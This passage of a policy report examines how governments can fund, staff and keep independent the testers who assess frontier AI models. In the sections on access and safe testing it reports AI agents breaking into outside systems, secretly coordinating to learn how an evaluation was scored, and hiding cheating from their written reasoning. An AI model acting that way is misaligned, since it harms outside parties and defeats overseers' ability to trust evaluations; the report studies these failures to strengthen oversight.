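| Australia: AI Safety Institute | A$29.9 million to set it up (announced in 2025) | None |

The figures for the five smaller institutes come from different years between 2022 and 2025, so they are only roughly comparable.

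Britain's institute is the best equipped of the testing bodies. It had tested more than 30 models by the time its parent department, DSIT (2026), published its annual report in July. According to AISI, it also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing power. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announces an extra £120 million, which Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts to $161 million. This would raise the institute's annual budget by about 60% if spread over three years, or nearly triple it if spent in one.

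The American centre gets a tiny share of the budget of its parent, NIST. Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion last year, including $55 million for AI research and measurement, of which $10 million went to the centre, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), a letter from House members. A loan from a federal technology fund brought the centre's total for 2026 to about $15 million, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. The administration has asked for $27 million for 2027.

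IFP estimates that the centre needs $26 million a year for a minimal version of its work and $84 million for all the work assigned to it in the administration's AI Action Plan. It also calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million to match Britain's spending as a share of the government budget. That comparison isn't very useful, because testing a model takes the same effort in a large country as in a small one.

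In June 2026 a House committee unanimously advanced a bill that would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year until 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the proposal because nobody could yet say how much the centre needed. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Obernolte that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). ABC News reports that OpenAI has also asked for more money for the centre.

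### Pay and recruitment

Thomas takes $1 million a year as the benchmark for a strong AI engineer's pay, far more than the British or American government offers. The AI Security Institute's August 2026 job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, gives pay bands from £65,000 to £145,000 (about $195,000). IFP assumes a specialist at the American centre would earn almost exactly that top figure, because the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington ends there.

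The British institute pays £145,000 in its highest band by adding a "technical allowance" of £70,395 to a base salary of £74,605. It has little room to go higher without paying testers more than the people in charge of them. The department offered up to £174,000 when it advertised for a director general to run all its work on AI and emerging technology (Dunton, 2026, *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG*).

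Hiring speed is a second obstacle. AI companies normally take one week from a specialist's application to their first day, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The commission enforces the rule that the British civil service must hire through fair and open competition. From 2024 it let the institute fill a small number of posts outside that rule, if the posts were of an agreed type and candidates passed technical and behavioural interviews. It monitored the results, then allowed more such appointments and offered the same arrangement to other organisations. It publishes the senior appointments so outsiders can see who got a post without open competition.

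The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists two of these appointments, a research engineer and a technical engagement lead, on 24-month contracts. Short contracts let the institute hire people who would never join the civil service permanently, but it has to keep replacing them and training their successors to use its tools.

The ordinary route is slower. Applicants for the advertised post face a screening call, a take-home exercise and three interviews. They then need security clearance, which normally requires five years' residence in Britain. The institute may hire people of any nationality, but the residence requirement makes it hard to recruit someone straight from a laboratory in San Francisco.

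The institute has drawn top technical talent despite lower salaries, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, and The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a staff of OpenAI and Google alumni. The institute offers its staff early access to several companies' models, freedom to publish and influence on government policy. These attractions would be weaker at a regulator whose engineers mostly checked paperwork, and they depend on developers continuing to share their models.

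Thomas doubts that the United States could solve the problem by paying more, because Congress does not write laws that let civil servants earn $1 million. The American centre has to use special hiring powers to pay even its senior researchers above the ordinary scale. It can also borrow staff from other agencies. Obernolte's bill would cap the centre's "critical technical experts". He proposed removing the cap but withdrew that amendment too.

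### What each level of access reveals

When an assessor investigates whether a new model could help a criminal break into a hospital's network, the findings depend on how much of the model and its developer the assessor can examine.

An assessor who can only query the model types requests as a customer would. The Star describes four of the British institute's experts trying to get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax, first by asking in various ways and then with a custom algorithm. Queries like these can reveal a weakness in the safeguards. But if the model refuses every request about the hospital, the assessor can't tell whether it could have helped.

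An assessor can answer that question by testing a version without safeguards to see how far the model gets. Testing the version with safeguards as well is better still. If the model breaks in every time without safeguards and never with them, the hospital's safety depends entirely on the safeguards, and the assessor knows to spend the remaining days testing those.

The reasoning a model writes out while working on a task helps to explain its result. It can show, for example, that the model guessed a password by brute force, or that it failed because the testers had made a mistake in the task. According to IFP, evaluators have to comb through hundreds of pages of this text to find such explanations. The text is incomplete evidence, since models that cheated in the British institute's tests often left the cheating out.

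Access to the weights lets the assessor train the model further. If a little extra training makes the model succeed at a task it had failed, it probably had the ability already, and someone who stole the weights could bring it out in the same way. The assessor can also study the model's internal activity for signs that it recognises that it is being tested. The assessor could run these experiments on the developer's computers, so the weights needn't leave the developer's building. An assessor that wants to work independently needs its own chips and staff who know how to use them.

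An assessor can learn things from internal documents and interviews that no test of the model can show, including which tests the developer ran but left out of its report, what went wrong during training, and whether anyone reads the alarms from its monitoring system. METR lowered its opinion of Anthropic's monitoring after reading examples that the company had kept out of the public version of its risk report.

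Voluntary testers seldom get all the staff, money, access and time they need. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports that developers limit outsiders' access to details of the model and to information about its effects on society.

### How many days testers get

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given its staff and outside testers only days to examine its latest models, compared with several months in the past. One person who tested GPT-4 said they were given six months. METR got three weeks with early versions of OpenAI's o3, which came out that month. Kalkar and colleagues also describe turnaround times too short for outside testers to reach confident conclusions.

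No one regularly publishes figures on testing time, so it is impossible to say how much time a typical tester gets today. The American executive order of June 2026 allows up to 30 days but sets no minimum.

Computers can do part of the work quickly. The fastest break-in to Britain's Zero Energy network took about five hours, and testers can run many attempts in parallel. People then have to read the transcripts, rule out cheating, rerun tests that gave odd results and discuss the findings with the developer. If the developer changes its safeguards in the final week, some of the results will be out of date.

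### A staffing estimate

A rough calculation shows how many testers a government would need to examine every important frontier model before release. The workload figures are assumptions, chosen to be plausible and easy to change:

- Five developers each release four models a year that need a test, which makes 20.
- The testers cover five areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, manipulation, and the strength of the safeguards.
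- Each area takes eight tester-weeks, such as four people working for two weeks.
- Half the models need a second round after the developer has fixed something, and that round takes half as much work.
- A tester works 44 weeks a year and spends half of them on tests before release.

The first round takes 800 tester-weeks (20 × 5 × 8) and the second takes 200 (10 × 5 × 4). Each tester supplies 22 weeks, so the total of 1,000 tester-weeks requires 46 testers.

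The last assumption matters a lot, because if testers spent three quarters of their time on tests before release, the same work would need only 31 people. But they might soon run out of difficult tests. IFP expects that a set of tests can run for many years before it needs major updates, which would free most of the staff to run them. Britain's experience with cyber tests suggests that updates are needed sooner. A model completed the institute's simulation of a small company's network in April 2026, and by December two models had beaten the much harder one.

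Staffing needs depend just as much on the number of models tested. The British institute has tested roughly a dozen a year since it opened. Under the same assumptions, that pace would require 28 testers, and testing forty releases a year would require 91.

The cost is modest. IFP estimates that a specialist costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads, and assumes one support worker for every six to ten technical staff. With its allowances for contractors, computing and other costs, the total for the 46 testers needed is between $23 million and $25 million. By the same method, $10 million pays for about 20 testers, fewer than half that number. If the government paid all 46 the $1 million salary given by Thomas, their salaries would total $46 million, about half the British institute's present budget. Governments could afford that, so the obstacle is probably their own pay rules.

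The estimate covers only the average workload, and releases often come close together. A first round takes 40 tester-weeks, so 46 testers working on nothing else can handle three models at once if developers give three weeks' notice, but only one if they give a week's. A government can therefore make up for a small staff by requiring longer notice, until two models need the same specialist at once.

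These resources would not be enough to cover ordinary AI products. The thousands of hiring tools, tutoring programs and customer-service agents on sale need assessors who know those fields. In the EU, few products require an outside assessor, and even those have faced a shortage of notified bodies.

### When a deadline lets a model through

Developers want a deadline, since an assessor without one could delay a product indefinitely. But someone has to decide in advance what happens if the assessor hasn't finished by then.

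In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal law that would require the American centre to evaluate frontier models before release. Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, explains in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the centre could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if the deadline passed before the evaluation was complete. The strength of the requirement would therefore depend on the centre's capacity to finish evaluations on time. Khan adds that some of the tests the proposal calls for don't exist yet, including agreed ways to measure loss of control or AI that improves itself.

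Suppose the deadline is four weeks and the centre has 20 testers. They can supply 80 tester-weeks, enough for two full assessments. If four developers submit models on the same day, the centre can assess two fully and let the other two be released untested, or give each model half an assessment. All four companies will have complied with the law, and customers may assume that the government has checked all four products.

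A developer that expected unfavourable findings could also exploit the deadline without breaking any rule, for example by submitting its model when the testers were busiest or by answering their questions slowly.

If a product must stay off the market until the assessor has finished, developers have a reason to cooperate and to support a larger budget for the assessor. When the FDA misses a review goal, for example, the product still has to wait for the agency's decision. But an understaffed assessor could hold back useful products for reasons unrelated to their safety.

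Under a compromise, the assessment period would begin only once the assessor had the model and all the documents it was entitled to, and would pause while the developer answered questions. The assessor could extend the deadline once by naming the test it still had to complete. If the assessor missed the new deadline, the developer could release the model to a limited group at first. The government would then disclose that the assessment was incomplete, so Congress could see whether it had funded enough testers.

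### Testing without causing harm

A test of dangerous abilities can itself do damage. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR found that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

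Claude Mythos 5 targeted a real software developer during a test by the British government's institute. Anthropic found that some of its models had broken into outside systems after a configuration error connected a supposed simulation to the internet.

An assessor therefore needs a secure place to test as well as people who can write good tests. The test network should have no connection to the internet. If a task involves email or a code repository, the testers must build imitations of these services and fill them with invented users. Passwords used in the test should not work outside it. Someone independent of the testing team should try to break out of the test environment before the team runs a powerful model in it.

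Tests also need people to watch them. The British institute's job advertisement says that frontier models can work independently for days, so a test that starts on a Friday may still be running on Sunday night. Keeping one person on watch around the clock takes 168 hours a week, and an employee averages about 31 after holidays, so each post needs six people. That would raise the estimate from 46 testers to 52 staff, not counting the people needed to build the secure network.

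Secrecy makes evaluations harder to run. If the EU orders a developer to turn off its logging during an evaluation, the developer may be unable to notice if the model escapes, so the evaluators have to do the monitoring themselves.

Isolation also makes a test less realistic. A model may behave differently if every website looks slightly wrong, or may work out that it is being tested. An assessor could reasonably accept less realism when testing a model with its safeguards removed, and use a more realistic setting for the version with safeguards. A government laboratory that held copies of several companies' model weights would also be an obvious target for spies.

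### Countries without leading developers

Most countries have no company that trains frontier models and will never have 46 people to test them. They can share the work, rely on someone else's assessment or put duties on the companies that sell to their citizens.

#### Joint tests

In November 2024 the European Commission and nine countries, including Britain, the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada and Australia, started an international network of AI safety institutes. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain coordinates it.

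In the first joint exercise, institutes tested one of Meta's Llama models and found that small differences in method could change the scores. In the second, led by Singapore, they tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including French, Japanese, Telugu and Kiswahili, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The models' safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The institutes also compared human reviewers with AI models that graded the answers, and the AI graders were less reliable in some languages than in others. A third exercise covered AI agents, including their tendency to leak private information or assist fraud.

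These exercises were mainly about how to test, and none decided whether a product could go on sale. The language results still matter for a small country, because an institute in Nairobi can find a failure in Kiswahili that testers in London would miss, even without access to unreleased models. It doesn't have to build its own software either. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several national institutes already use Inspect, the British institute's free testing tool.

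#### Recognising another country's assessment

Under mutual recognition, one country accepts another's tests. Thomas attributes to Google the idea that each country should test its own companies' models and accept the others' approvals. This would spare developers a dozen versions of the same test and let a country like Canada benefit from American access to classified knowledge about weapons.

The medical device regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States accept a single audit of a manufacturer's quality system, but each decides for itself whether a device may be sold. AI assessment could be divided in a similar way, with one well-equipped institute measuring what a model can do and each government judging whether the risk is acceptable in its own country.

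Canada would still need a few specialists to check that the report covered the version on sale in Canada, with the same safeguards and tools, and that the testers had enough time. It could not sensibly recognise a result without access to the report, and the American centre stopped publishing its assessments in the summer of 2026.

The home government also has a conflict of interest, because it wants its companies to succeed abroad. Britain's loss of access in September showed how quickly the US government can put its own interests first. An American test in English would also be of little use for judging how a model responds to users in Korean.

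A country can also regulate the businesses inside its borders that offer foreign models. Thomas suggests this for the United States, but it would suit smaller countries too. Cloud companies would be allowed to host only registered models that had passed a test. The government would pay to test open-weight models. A business that used one would have to declare, under penalty, that it had not weakened the safeguards. These rules would work better for companies than for private users, who can download a model from anywhere.

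#### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea has gone further than most countries of its size by writing duties for AI businesses into law. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Businesses that offer "high-impact" AI, in fields such as healthcare, energy, hiring and loans, must manage its risks, provide human oversight and keep records of these measures. They must also tell users that they are dealing with AI.

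Developers of the largest models must also identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and report the results to the science ministry. This applies to models that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train and meet other conditions set by decree. Large foreign companies without an office in the country must appoint a local representative whom officials can question.

The Act doesn't require companies to get permission before releasing a product. The ministry can investigate a suspected violation and order the company to stop it. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least the first year. A fine that size is irrelevant to a company with billions in revenue. The order itself, and the embarrassment of defying it in an important market, are more likely to influence the company.

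The Act gives South Korea a legal claim to safety information that Britain, with a far larger institute, can only request. But South Korea's institute, planned for about 30 people, would have trouble judging the quality of foreign developers' risk assessments for every major model. South Korea could make better use of the law by sharing that work with the institutes in Japan and Singapore, if developers allowed it to send their reports abroad.

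## Independence from developers and from government

An assessor with enough staff, money, access and time may still withhold unfavourable findings if reporting them could mean losing a client or funding. The best evidence on how to prevent this comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in India.

### The auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire and pay an outside auditor for a yearly audit. The auditor measures the plant's pollution and reports to the state regulator. When the experiment began, auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for false reports.

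Despite these rules, plants paid an average of only about 24,000 rupees for an audit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, estimate that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in their sample, cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors therefore probably reported readings they had never taken.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, about half of them kept the old system. For the other half, chosen at random, the researchers and the regulator changed four things:

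- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees per plant.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings on unannounced visits.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

Under the old system, 29% of audit results falsely put a plant within the legal limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

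The plants' average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports as 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report, since the regulator often threatened to close plants far above the limit but was lenient with those just over it.

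Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. The pollution that auditors reported jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which is separate but weaker evidence that the bonus helped. A central fund would probably achieve little without assigned auditors, because plants could still pick lenient ones. According to J-PAL, Gujarat introduced random assignment across the state in 2015, using software that leaves neither auditors nor officials any choice.

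### How far the result applies to AI

The old system in Gujarat resembled the EU's notified bodies and the American IVOs. In each, the company usually chooses and pays an assessor that could lose its official status for bad work. That threat did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest, so it would be unwise to rely on it for AI.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes grading an AI audit on three scores, one of which depends on who engages and pays the auditor. The lowest score becomes the overall grade, so excellent evidence can't make up for an auditor that the company hired. The case for such a strict rule is that under the old system in Gujarat, readers had no way to tell which reports to believe, even though most results were not false passes.

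Repeat checks would suit AI well when the assessor's finding is a measurement, such as how often a chatbot encourages self-harm. Officials could keep the version of the system that the assessor tested and rerun some of the tests. If they rechecked a random 20% of reports, an assessor that slanted ten reports would have an 89% chance of having at least one of them rechecked. Repeat checks would work less well for an opinion that a developer's safety framework is adequate, because two honest experts could disagree.

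Random assignment is harder to use for frontier models. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, all doing the same standard measurements. Only a few organisations can test a frontier model, and a random draw might send a biosecurity specialist to test a model's hacking ability. Kalkar and colleagues propose that an independent fund administrator choose the assessor by competence and rotate the work where several qualify. The developer could object to an assessor with a conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but could not pick a replacement. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when they need a long time to learn a client's business, as assessors of frontier models probably would.

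The fund would need compulsory contributions. Kalkar and colleagues point to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees American auditors and collects fees that companies must pay by law. They contrast it with Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts. Meta cannot take back the initial $130 million it put into a trust for the board, and it can't end a board member's contract without the trustees' consent. But the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust.

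The proposed AI fund would pay assessors for completing agreed stages of work, whatever they found. Part of the money would go into a reserve for repeating tests and investigating incidents, and neither the companies nor the original assessor could veto its use. The fund resembles the FDA's pool of user fees, except that FDA staff do the reviews themselves.

Honest reports may change little without penalties. The dirtiest plants in Gujarat cut their pollution because they expected the regulator to act on the reports. California's IVO law attaches no consequence to a bad assessment, so more truthful IVO assessments would help buyers but give developers less reason to fix problems than the Gujarat plants had.

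### The Boeing 737 MAX

An assessor with strong legal powers can also become dependent on a company by leaving too much of the work to it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies new airliners, has long authorised manufacturers' employees to do much of the checking for it, because it lacks the staff to examine every part and the manufacturer knows the aircraft best. Boeing selected and paid the employees who did this work on the 737 MAX.

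Boeing had added software called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down if a sensor indicated it was pointing too steeply upwards. The software relied on one sensor at a time. False readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

In September 2020, the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives published an investigation that found Boeing had withheld important information from the FAA. For example, Boeing had not told the FAA that in a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated and judged the result catastrophic. The safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. The committee also described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own engineers after Boeing objected.

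In a 2016 internal survey of Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

Congress changed the law in December 2020 but still let the FAA delegate work to manufacturers' employees. The FAA must now approve each employee who acts for it, and these employees may contact its staff directly. A manufacturer must disclose safety-critical information, and a manager who interferes with the delegated work risks a fine. The FAA must also check the assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates certain decisions on new or critical features. In February 2024 an expert panel that Congress had required found that Boeing's reorganised unit gave managers fewer opportunities to retaliate against these employees, though they could still do so through pay and furloughs.

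An AI regulator would probably have to delegate too, since developers already run far more tests than a government could. The 737 MAX case suggests that the regulator's own staff should check the assumptions on which the safety argument depends. Anthropic's safety case, for example, depends partly on its monitoring. A regulator could let Anthropic run routine tests of the model while the regulator's staff try to get harmful actions past the monitoring.

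### Protection from the government of the day

A government can influence its assessor without changing test results, by appointing a loyal head, dismissing an awkward one, cutting the budget or withholding a report. The American testing centre has little protection against this, as its loss of a director within days and the end of its published reports show. Britain's institute publishes more, but no statute guarantees that it can continue.

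The Office for Budget Responsibility, which makes Britain's official economic forecasts, has stronger protection. The chancellor needs the consent of a parliamentary committee to appoint or dismiss its chair. The law also gives the office complete discretion over how it does its work, so it can publish a forecast that embarrasses the government that funds it. An AI institute would have to withhold details that could help an attacker, but a duty to publish a summary of every assessment by a fixed date would make it obvious when a report was missing.

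#### *Trump v. Slaughter*

On 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court made it much harder to protect the head of an agency from dismissal. It ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not stop the president from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. A 1935 decision had allowed such limits, and dozens of agencies led by boards have similar ones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Trump has also fired Democratic members of agencies that protect people from discrimination at work and from unsafe products, as Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports.

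The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, who must therefore be able to remove anyone who uses that power. An agency uses executive power when it carries out a law against private parties, for example by making binding rules, deciding cases or suing in federal court. A new AI regulator that could stop a release would almost certainly be using executive power. On the same day, the court upheld the Federal Reserve governors' protection from removal because of that institution's "distinct historical tradition", which an AI regulator would not have. The dissenting judges predicted chaos over who else the ruling covers.

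Congress still has other ways to limit a president's influence. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or a majority large enough to need a vote from the opposition party. Either rule could block a politically motivated order against a developer, but it could also prevent the agency from stopping a dangerous model in time.

#### Whether a private board is better protected

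Thomas relies on a private board for independence because the president could not dismiss its members. FINRA's board has this protection at present, but it may not last. A company challenging FINRA can put it in a dilemma, which Quinn Emanuel's *FINRA Under Fire* describes. If FINRA is private, Congress may have given it too much power without government oversight. If it is part of the government, Morgan's objection about appointments applies. The courts have not settled the matter:

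- In November 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. It did not rule on appointments.
- In March 2026 another appeals court rejected a challenge on procedural grounds, but indicated that the man FINRA had punished might otherwise have had a right to a jury trial.
- In April 2026 two securities firms and their chief executive filed a lawsuit that combines all the main constitutional objections.

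FINRA's opponents have since gained another argument from *Slaughter*. The foundation where Morgan works cites the ruling in its *Kielczewski v. SEC* brief to argue that no executive power may exist outside the president's control, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Urges D.C. Circuit to Declare FINRA Order Unlawful*.

An AI body could be easier to challenge than FINRA, which no statute created. Thomas wants Congress to make the new body's rules binding, and either name its first independent board members or set up a committee to select them. It would then look more like the PCAOB, a private non-profit that Congress created in 2002. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down the limits on removing the PCAOB's members because those limits left the president with too little control.

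In Thomas's design, the president would still control a private board's supervisor, who could reject the board's budget and rewrite its rules. Thomas would limit rewriting to certain subjects and require public comment, written reasons and court review. These limits would help, but a hostile supervisor could do a lot of damage by rejecting budgets alone.

Private status also reduces transparency. Bodies like FINRA are exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, according to Ryan's *Quasi-Governmental Prosecution After Jarkesy* (2026). Ryan, a former FINRA enforcement official, now works for a group that challenges regulators in court. Campaigners could use the Act to sue for the government's secret AI testing framework, but couldn't use it against a private regulator unless Congress extended it to cover such bodies.

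Thomas's argument is stronger for testing and publication than for enforcement. A non-profit that tested models and published the results would make no binding rules and punish nobody, so *Slaughter* would probably threaten it much less. Congress could guarantee its funding and its access to models, and leave the power to stop a release with officials who answer to the president. A president would then have trouble hiding the non-profit's findings but could still ignore them.

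### Learning from the industry without depending on it

Assessors need close contact with developers, because without it they might test for outdated problems. Most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them, and OpenAI's explanations of its safeguards helped the British institute find weaknesses in them. Thomas proposes that developers lend staff to the committees that draft technical rules, so that the rules keep up with the technology.

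Evaluators usually need the developer's permission to get access. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article on designing an AI regulator, developers currently grant access one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements. An evaluator who publishes harsh criticism therefore has reason to worry that the company won't grant access again. Kalkar and colleagues worry that evaluators who work inside AI companies will come to see evaluation as a service to the developer.

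Earlier audits of hiring software show how this can happen. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) describes how Pymetrics helped frame the questions that its auditors asked. HireVue made people sign a confidentiality agreement before they could read its audit. The paper also cites Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned consulting fees from Enron as well as audit fees and feared losing a lucrative client.

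Some psychologists argue that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. In the Gujarat experiment, the same auditors became more truthful when their incentives changed, which gives some reason for optimism. But they spent about three days a year at each plant, and an evaluator who works in a developer's office for months has far more time to make friends and adopt the company's view of what is reasonable.

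#### Job moves

An official who hopes to join a company later could go easy on it, or could be tough to show how much they know, and there is evidence for both. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. Ed deHaan and colleagues found in 2015 that SEC lawyers who left for law firms that defend clients against the SEC had, on the whole, been tougher enforcers.

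The temptation could be strong in AI, because leading developers pay far more than the British institute, and its staff on short contracts soon have to think about their next job. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for moves in both directions. A long ban on working for any developer would probably scare off the best recruits. A narrower rule would bar staff for a year or two from assessing a former employer, and take them off any assessment of a company they are discussing a job with.

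#### Shared research

Assessors and developers both need better tests, and developing all of them separately would be wasteful. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, is one model for sharing the cost. The US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle manufacturers fund it jointly, while committees independent of both evaluate its projects. A similar institute could develop AI tests with industry money without letting the companies decide which results were sound.

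### What staff may tell an assessor

Employees often know a product's weaknesses before outside testers do. Their freedom to talk became a public issue on 9 October 2026, when OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

OpenAI said it dismissed the three safety researchers for a "breach of trust" and that an investigation had found they broke clear policies on sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It gave no further details of what they had done.

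The researchers gave a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, the evaluator it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, the researchers also said they feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

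Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and both may be partly true, since a researcher can have a good safety reason for sharing something and still break a rule. But even if OpenAI was justified, colleagues who don't know exactly what they are allowed to share will probably say less to the next evaluator.

Existing whistleblower laws leave much of this problem unsolved. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to a colleague with authority to investigate. The law does not cover an ordinary conversation with a private evaluator like METR. An employee may also have useful information long before there is a danger to report.

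Developers and assessors could settle most questions about what staff may disclose before an assessment begins. A written agreement would list the subjects staff may discuss, and the assessor would accept a legal duty to protect trade secrets. If a company believed an employee had said too much, an outside arbiter would review the case before the company could dismiss the employee. Staff should not be free to disclose everything, because companies have secrets worth protecting, including details that could help someone steal a model.

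### A checklist of safeguards

| Safeguard | Evidence | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the developer chooses the assessor and pays a fixed fee from a compulsory fund | False reports fell by about 80% in Gujarat | Strong for the whole package, but unknown for each part |
| Officials repeat a random sample of tests without warning | Part of the Gujarat package; PIP's assessor announced every visit and missed the fraud | Good for measurements, weak for matters of judgement |
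| The regulator's own staff check critical assumptions | The FAA did not learn how slowly a pilot had reacted to MCAS | One thoroughly investigated failure |
| Staff may speak to the assessor under rules agreed in advance | Boeing employees feared reporting pressure; OpenAI dismissed three researchers | Good from Boeing, disputed at OpenAI |
| The law guarantees the assessor's access | Britain's institute lost early access to American models in September 2026 | Clear that voluntary access can fail, but a legal right may not withstand foreign pressure |
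| The assessor publishes a summary without asking permission | The American centre's reports stopped without explanation | Suggestive, since nobody has shown that officials suppressed a finding |
| In the United States, a separate body tests while officials enforce | *Slaughter* and the lawsuits against FINRA | Legal reasoning that no court has tested for AI |
| Staff don't assess a former or likely future employer | Patent examiners favoured later employers, but SEC lawyers mostly did not | Mixed |
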